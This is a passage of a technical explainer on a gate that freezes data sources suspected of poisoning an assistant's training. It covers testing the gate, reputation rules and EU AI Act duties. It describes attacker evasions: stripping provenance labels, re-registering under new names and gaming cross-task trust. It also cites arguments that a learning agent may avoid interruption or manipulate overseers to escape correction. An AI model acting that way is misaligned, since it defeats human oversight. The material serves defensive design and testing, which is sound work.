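A source that mixes in hostile items at a steady rate can also stay better than neutral forever. At the higher base rate, it can do so if fewer than 11.5 per cent of its judged items are hostile. The limit would be 34.3 per cent if both totals faded at the same speed, so counting bad behaviour for longer makes the ledger about three times as strict.

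But this strictness affects honest sources equally. If reviewers wrongly judge 11.5 per cent of an honest source's items to be hostile, its record looks the same as the attacker's. At a base rate of 5 per cent, an error rate of 1.3 per cent is enough to bring an honest source down to neutral. A company whose reviewers make more mistakes than that should improve their accuracy before lengthening its penalties.

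Kumar and Sahaym warn that these figures describe how the rule behaves under its own assumptions and do not guarantee protection. They set the simulation's detector scores by hand. In their main experiments, a source's identity alone revealed whether its documents were hostile, so the results do not show that the ledger can detect attackers.

The ledger also lets a good record, however long, reduce the estimated odds that a new document is hostile by at most a factor of four. If the detector puts the chance at 50 per cent, the best possible record lowers it to 20 per cent. The company could use a similar limit so that Organisation A's good record never exempts its votes from checks. It should also keep A's lifetime limit on items in force after probation, because an attacker cannot get around that limit by behaving well temporarily.

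### Returning under a new identity

A source with a bad record may find it easier to start again under another name than to rebuild its reputation. In Assumpcao and Villas's system, an attacker with a reputation of 0.05 would need 17 good rounds to recover, but a new client starts with a reputation of 1. Shrestha and Joshi start new clients at 0.6 and assume the server can verify every client's identity.

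Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, tested how a newcomer can exploit trust earned on a different task. They used published results from 14 AI agents performing tasks in apps, such as those for notes, phone calls and payments. A routing program gave each task to the agent with the highest estimated skill. When an agent had few results for an app, the program also counted the agent's results from related apps, at a tenth of the weight.

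The researchers then added an agent with a perfect record on notes and no ability at phone tasks. The program estimated its phone skill as

(0.1 × number of note tasks × 1) / (0.1 × number of note tasks) = 1

The number of tasks cancels out, so a single successful note task gave the newcomer a perfect estimated score for phone tasks. The program then chose it over agents that could actually do phone tasks. The loss of skill, compared with always choosing the best agent, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting how many note tasks a newcomer could complete would not have helped, since one was enough.

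The program reduced the loss to zero by ignoring an agent's results from other apps until the agent had tried the app in question. An attacker can get around this rule by deliberately failing one phone task, but it then needs 64 successful note tasks to win phone tasks again, which bring its estimated score to 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. After two or more failures, even 64 successes were not enough. Xia and Wang do not claim to stop attackers who create many identities.

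The company should likewise not let a new organisation's good votes on printer settings earn it trust on questions about suppliers. It should also set the starting weight so that a removed organisation gains nothing by signing up again under a new name. If only 1 per cent of newcomers are bad, the earlier formula justifies full weight from the start. But if seven bad organisations that were removed sign up again among 93 honest newcomers, 7 per cent of newcomers are bad. That is about the same share as among restored sources, so both groups should start at a weight of about a third.

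This delays every honest newcomer's contribution. The company can shorten the delay for organisations whose identity is hard to fake, for instance by checking company registrations and payment details. If these checks show that a newcomer is an organisation the company has already removed, its old record and item count should carry over to the new account.

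## Testing that the gate works and keeps working

A gate can fail without anyone noticing. If one training program uses last month's copy of the freeze list, Organisation A's votes will keep changing the assistant while the company's records show A as frozen. The company should test the gate before relying on it, and again after every change to the software. Any test that involves training should run on a copy of the system, so that planted faults and hostile votes never reach users.

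### The isolation test

The first test checks that a frozen source has no forward influence. The company freezes Organisation A, trains the assistant on a week's votes and saves the result. It then replaces A's votes from that week with random ones and repeats the training from the same starting weights. The test passes only if both runs produce the same weights and optimiser state.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the votes, so both runs need the same *seed* (the number from which a program generates its random choices). Processors that work in parallel may also add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the last digits. To tell a small leak from rounding, the company should first repeat the training with nothing changed and, if the results differ, make the calculations run in a fixed order.

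| What changes in the second run | Required result | Fault that the comparison can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Identical | Uncontrolled randomness |
| A's votes, with A active | Different | A test that cannot detect any change |
| The content of A's votes, with A frozen | Identical | A program that still trains on frozen votes |
| The number of A's votes, with A frozen | Identical | A program that still counts frozen votes |

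The last comparison matters because a source can affect training even when the program uses none of its votes. Suppose the program skips A's votes but still divides the total gradient by the number of votes received. If A sent 100,000 votes instead of 100, the divisor would roughly double, and everyone else's votes would have about half their usual effect. If the program shuffles all the votes before skipping A's, extra votes from A also change the order of the rest. The program should remove frozen votes before it counts or shuffles anything.

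A run of a few hundred steps is enough if it covers everything the real run does, including saving the model, restarting after a crash and using a replay buffer. The test does not measure the source's past influence, because both runs start from the same weights.

To test the gate on an agent's memory, the company asks a set of questions, replaces the text of A's frozen notes, and asks the same questions again. The same records must reach the model both times. Checking that the notes are marked as frozen is not enough, because Shen and colleagues found searches that ignored such marks.

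### Noninterference

Computer security has a name for the property that this test checks. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced *noninterference* as a way to define security without describing any particular mechanism. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains it as a comparison between two runs of a machine. One run includes everyone's actions, and the other leaves out the actions of a user who should have no effect. The machine is secure if an observer always gets the same output from both:

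output after all actions = output after all actions except that user's

A test can only try some of the votes that A might send. Rushby proves that three simpler conditions guarantee the result for every possible sequence of actions. Applied to the assistant, they concern the part of the system's state that can affect the model, such as the weights, the training queue and the seed:

- A new vote from a frozen source leaves this part unchanged.
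- If two copies of the system agree on this part, they still agree after the same next step.
- Two copies that agree on this part give the same outputs.

Engineers can check these conditions one program at a time, starting with the program that loads the votes. The proof covers only their description of the system, so the company still needs to test the real software.

Strict noninterference would also forbid restoration, because restoring A lets its held votes affect the assistant. Rushby's report deals with a similar problem in an encryption device, where messages may pass from the private side to the public network only through the encryption unit or a bypass for addresses. An action on the private side may therefore affect the network only if one of those two components acts in between. The corresponding rule for the gate is that A's held votes may affect the assistant only after a reviewer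 has decided to restore A.

Both runs of the isolation test should therefore use the same reviewer decisions and include the monitoring program. If the program compares Organisation B with an average that includes A's frozen votes, changing those votes could get B frozen and so change the model.

### The restoration test

For this test, the company uses an organisation it knows to be sound, such as a test account whose votes come from the company's own experts. It freezes the account for three weeks, releases it, and checks whether the result matches the written policy. It should not compare the result with a model that had no freeze, because the difference in training order would make the two models differ even if the gate worked correctly.

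If the policy is to replay 300 held votes over six weeks, each weekend's training should include 50 of them. Someone who did not write the gate can write a short program that builds each week's correct training set directly from the policy. The gate passes if its sets match the program's exactly, each held vote enters training once, and the account's weight, trust record, access and notes return as planned. Training on the gate's sets and on the program's sets with the same seed should then produce identical models.

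The company should repeat the test and crash the program during a weekend's training, because it may replay the same votes twice when it restarts. The company should also freeze the account again after two weeks of replay and check that the other 200 votes are still in the hold buffer.

### The review test

To test the reviewers, the company mixes cases with known answers into their queue. It might create a bad case by having its own staff cast votes to promote a supplier, and a sound one by having them vote honestly and then raising the flag on purpose. Reviewers should know that the queue includes test cases, but not which ones they are.

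About a quarter of these cases should be bad, as in the real queue. If most were bad, reviewers might learn to confirm freezes. Adding one bad and three sound cases a week would give the company 50 bad cases in about a year. It would also raise the load from 7 to 7.8 cases a day, which would lengthen the average wait from one day to five if the team can decide eight cases a day.

The probation schedule was based on the assumption that reviewers catch 80 per cent of bad sources. A suitable pass mark is 35 out of 50 bad sources, because a team that catches 80 per cent would fail about 3 per cent of the time. A team that catches only 60 per cent would still pass about 10 per cent of the time. The test can therefore expose a serious problem, but not a small decline.

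### How many drills are enough

A *drill* is one full trial of the gate, from flag to restoration or removal. If the gate fails in 1 per cent of drills, the chance that n independent drills all succeed is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent at n = 299, so about 300 drills without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the gate fails in less than 1 per cent of drills.

| Drills | Failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
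|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Repeating a drill 300 times with the same seed counts as one drill. The company needs to vary the source, the amount of data, the timing of the freeze and the route into the learner. If it ran 30 drills in each of ten set-ups, and success depended only on the set-up, it would have ten independent results. Ten successes would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26 per cent.

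The result also applies only to the conditions tested in the drills. Three hundred drills with faulty sensors are weak evidence of how the gate would perform against an attacker, who can look for the conditions in which it fails. Even at a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, someone who can make 200 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

### What to measure in operation

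After the gate enters service, the company should track six measures.

| Measure | How to count it | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| False freezes | Frozen sources that were sound, as a share of all freezes | Reviewers' mistakes, since the company rarely learns the truth |
| Missed sources | Planted bad sources that the monitoring program fails to flag | Planted sources that are easier to spot than real ones |
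| Time frozen | Median and longest time from freeze to decision | Leaving out sources that are still waiting |
| Reversals | Freezes that reviewers reverse, as a share of decisions | Changes in both the flags and the reviewers |
| Leakage after a freeze | Frozen items, or records derived from them, that reach training or the search results | Missing labels |
| Harm after restoration | Restored sources that reviewers later confirm as bad, and the damage they did | Too short a follow-up period |

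Leakage should be zero, so a single case is reason to stop training until someone finds the cause. The other measures need more interpretation. On the illustrative figures used so far, careful reviewers reverse 72 per cent of freezes. That rate would fall to 50 per cent if they began to agree with the flag without thinking in 30 per cent of cases, or if they stayed careful and the share of correct flags rose from 26 to 57 per cent. The cases with known answers can distinguish the two explanations, because careful reviewers clear 90 per cent of sound cases and the less careful ones only 63 per cent.

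Bad sources that the gate misses are hard to find by random checks. In the example, only one of the 965 unflagged organisations is bad, so a sample of 50 has a 5 per cent chance of including it. Planting known bad sources is a faster way to estimate what share the gate misses.

### When the gate itself fails

If the service that holds the freeze list stops working, the company can block all training, let every source through, or use the last saved list. With the usual values (H = 20 and B = 1) and 35 organisations frozen, the daily results are:

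| While the service is down | Daily result |
|---|---|
| Train with the last saved list | 944 |
| Train on every source | 790 |
| Do not train | 0 |

The last saved list is best, although it misses new flags. Not training lets the company use the saved votes later, even though it looks like the worst option, whereas the company may not be able to remove the effect of hostile votes once it has trained on them. Letting every source through becomes worse than not training if a bad source does more than 99 times as much harm as a sound one does good, as it might with a backdoor. A reasonable rule is to use the saved list for one weekend and then stop training until the service returns.

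The training program must also distinguish a missing list from an empty one. If it treats a failed request as an empty list, an outage releases every frozen source. The company should test this by switching the service off during a run and by sending the program a damaged list.

A frozen source could also get around the freeze by removing the provenance label from its data. The program should treat all unlabelled data as coming from a single unknown source, which stays frozen until someone identifies the data. To test this, the company can submit votes with missing or damaged labels and check that they all go to the hold buffer.

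A detector fault may freeze hundreds of sources at once, which overloads the reviewers and gives the remaining sources more influence. The company can set a limit, such as 5 per cent of sources per week, above which training pauses and a person investigates. The limit should not simply block further freezes, because an attacker could then reach it by getting other organisations flagged, and send hostile votes without being frozen.

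People may also provoke flags to silence a rival. A competitor of Organisation A's favourite supplier could file complaints about A, or persuade a few of A's staff to vote suspiciously. A complaint should therefore lead to a check of the votes, never to an automatic freeze. The company should also record who raised each flag and how the review ended. If 72 per cent of flags are normally reversed, then among 100 honest people who have each raised ten flags, about four would have all ten reversed by chance, so such a record justifies only a closer look.

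### Separating the powers

No one should be able to flag a source, freeze it, decide its case and edit the log.

| Power | Who should have it | Risk if the same person also has another power |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Monitoring staff and their program | With the power to decide, they could remove a rival |
| Freeze or release | The operators of the training system | With the power to decide, they could release a source without review |
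| Decide | Reviewers | With access to the log, they could change their reasons after an appeal |
| Manage the log | A separate security team, which can add corrections but not erase entries | With the power to freeze, it could hide a freeze that nobody approved |

The company can test this by having each of the four groups attempt all four actions. Only four of the 16 attempts should succeed. System administrators can often bypass such limits, so the company needs a second copy of the log on a system they do not control. A small company may not have enough staff for four groups, but it should at least keep the reviewers separate from the people who raise flags and keep the log out of both groups' reach.

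### Whether the learner can affect its own gate

The assistant has some influence over its own gate, because staff vote on the answers it writes. It would have more influence if it also summarised cases for the reviewers or could edit the freeze list. A learning system that people sometimes interrupt may also learn to avoid the interruptions.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

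Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and not as part of its task. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on how the agent estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods adjust their estimates towards different targets:

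Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of future rewards. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.9, and the best next action is worth 10, but a person forces the robot to stop, which is worth 0. Q-learning's target is 9 and Sarsa's is 0, so only Sarsa learns to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also show how to repair Sarsa by computing its target from an action the agent would have chosen itself, instead of the forced one.

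The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so it must sometimes ignore an interruption. The chance that it obeys can rise towards 100 per cent, but only slowly. Under one schedule the proof allows, the agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps. A freeze that let through 7 per cent of a source's votes would fail the isolation test.

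The result applies only partly to a freeze, because interrupting an action differs from interrupting learning. When a person stops the robot, it still records accurately what happened. A freeze removes data, and the researchers warn in a footnote that removing interrupted experiences or altering training examples is also likely to introduce bias. Suppose that recommending Supplier X earns 100 votes a week and recommending Supplier Y earns 50, but the company freezes the organisations behind 60 of X's votes. That leaves 40 votes for X and 50 for Y in training, so the assistant can learn to recommend Y, which attracts fewer flags, without any attempt to avoid the gate.

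The researchers also leave open whether methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers often train chat assistants with such methods. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out that when there are several learners, they may learn from each other's interruptions as well as their own, and that the 2016 definition does not naturally extend to this case.

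A more capable agent might try to influence the people who can overrule it. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected gains from making human intervention less likely. Even a goal of promoting human welfare may not prevent this, because manipulating a few overseers barely reduces the welfare of a whole population. The argument is theoretical, and Clark accepts that it doesn't show how strong the incentive is or how many real systems have it. Under certain conditions, an agent that is unsure of its goal would prefer to defer to people.

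Nothing in the example suggests that the office assistant has such aims, but the precautions take little effort. The company should keep freeze decisions and reviewers' comments out of the assistant's training data, give it no access to the freeze list or the log, and not let it summarise cases about its own training. If reviewers need summaries from another model, the company can leave the summaries out of a random half of the known-answer cases and compare reviewers' error rates with and without them.

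### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for *high-risk* systems on human oversight (Article 14) and on robustness and security (Article 15). High-risk systems include many used in employment, education and essential services, so the rules would probably cover an assistant that ranks job applicants but not one that recommends printer paper.

Article 14, as reproduced by INNOQ in *Article 14*, requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) lists what those people must be able to do, including understanding the system's limitations and staying aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a stop button or something similar, according to the text quoted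 by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A gate meets only some of these requirements, because a reviewer who can freeze a data source cannot necessarily stop the assistant.

Article 15 is closer to the gate's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of systems that keep learning in use must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group and then retrained on its own decisions, which could strengthen the bias. The company can make such a loop easier to stop by labeling the system's own outputs as a separate source that it can freeze.

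Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. A gate could be part of these measures, but the article does not require one, and passing the tests above would not prove compliance.

Neither article applies yet. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date for high-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety law is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

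The official text on EUR-Lex leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 15 unchanged, but the European Commission may limit specific requirements for some of the product-based systems where other EU law gives equivalent protection. It must set out the details by 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market before the rules apply are generally covered only if their design changes significantly after that date. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.
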